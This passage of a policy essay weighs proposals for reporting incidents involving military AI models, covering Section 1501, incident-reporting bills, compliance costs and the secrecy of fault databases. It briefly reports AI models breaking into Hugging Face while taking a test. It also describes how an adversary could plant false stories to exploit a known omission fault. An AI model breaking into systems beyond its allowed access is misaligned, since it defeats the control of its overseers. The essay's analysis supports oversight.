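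A developer has to report only what it knows or reasonably believes, and it may not know what its model does on a classified network. In the Selm case, the company would have nothing to report until the Pentagon told it about the missing evidence. Congress would also receive the information in separate pieces. The annual report under Section 1501 goes to the defense committees, while notices under the AI Incident Reporting Act go to party leaders and several committee chairs, including those for intelligence but not the armed services.

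Alejandro Ortega's 2025 proposal would tie incident reporting to a "national security case," which a developer would write before deploying an advanced model to explain why the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would later notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help revise the developer's safety and security procedures. Ortega modeled the plan on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The case would be useful in classified work because it would give an investigator specific claims to check. If a developer had written that its model reports contrary evidence at least 99 percent of the time, a few hundred test summaries could show whether that was plausible.

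Civilian proposals rely more on voluntary reporting. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggested a national hub to which companies and whistleblowers could report AI failures. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST run a voluntary program with a national database. An analyst could not submit a secret cable to either, but her agency could send a description of the fault without the secrets, which would help other users of the model.

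### Cost, delay and secrecy

Wiley's lawyers warn that section 1501 would add to contractors' compliance burden. The work of reading the reports seems manageable. If one in 1,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users filed a report each month, reviewers would get 1,300. At 20 minutes each, that is about 430 hours of work a month, or three full-time staff. Serious investigations would take much more work, and a company subject to several laws might have to report the same theft to two departments on different deadlines. A shared form would reduce that burden.

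The same lawyers expect that companies may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every weakness becomes reportable. Congress could exempt models still in development, but this could exclude some of the most informative incidents. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were taking a test at the time. It seems better to promise not to use early reports against a company in contract decisions, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does for regulation.

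Reporting need not slow adoption much. The official could restrict a model's use in either a program-level or a department-wide case, but only a department-wide case would require validation of the fixes before use continues. Some interruptions could still do harm, for example if a headquarters lost its planning software during an attack. Section 1501 contains no emergency waiver of the validation rule, so an official might downgrade the case instead. An explicit waiver with a short time limit would be more honest than downgrading the case and would leave a record that Congress could examine.

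The definitions are a harder problem. Wiley's alert calls them "incredibly broad" and notes that the draft does not define harm. If staff must report every bad answer, they may overwhelm the official with trivial reports or start ignoring the rule. A narrow definition is easier to follow but misses more. A U.S. Senate bill (2026), which Senator Mark Warner's office published in July, defines an AI security incident as an event that makes it easier to extract information about a system without permission or to manipulate the system to undermine its security. The missing refrigeration reports would not meet that definition, because nobody attacked the model.

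Congress could keep the broad definition for reporting and set a higher bar for taking a model out of use. The department could then publish examples of what to report, such as a summary that leaves out contrary evidence. Software could also file some incident reports automatically, for instance when a summary cites none of the reports from one source. This would catch some of the faults that busy analysts miss, and the logs would show how many summaries were produced in total, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

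A central collection of faults in military AI would also be worth stealing. If an enemy knew that a model ignores reports that contradict the premise of a user's question, it could plant a false story and expect the model to leave out the evidence against it. Hackers have stolen sensitive records from the US government before, including background-check records on 21.5 million people, a theft from its personnel office that the government admitted in 2015. Keeping each report in its own compartment would limit the damage from a theft, but then nobody could see that several offices had found the same fault.

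A compromise would be a central index that lists, for each incident, the model version, the type of fault and the office holding the files. The evidence would stay in that office, and a small team with broad clearances could open it when a pattern appeared. A thief who obtained the index would still learn which models had which weaknesses, so the department would need to guard it closely and remove access to a model quickly when a serious fault had no fix.
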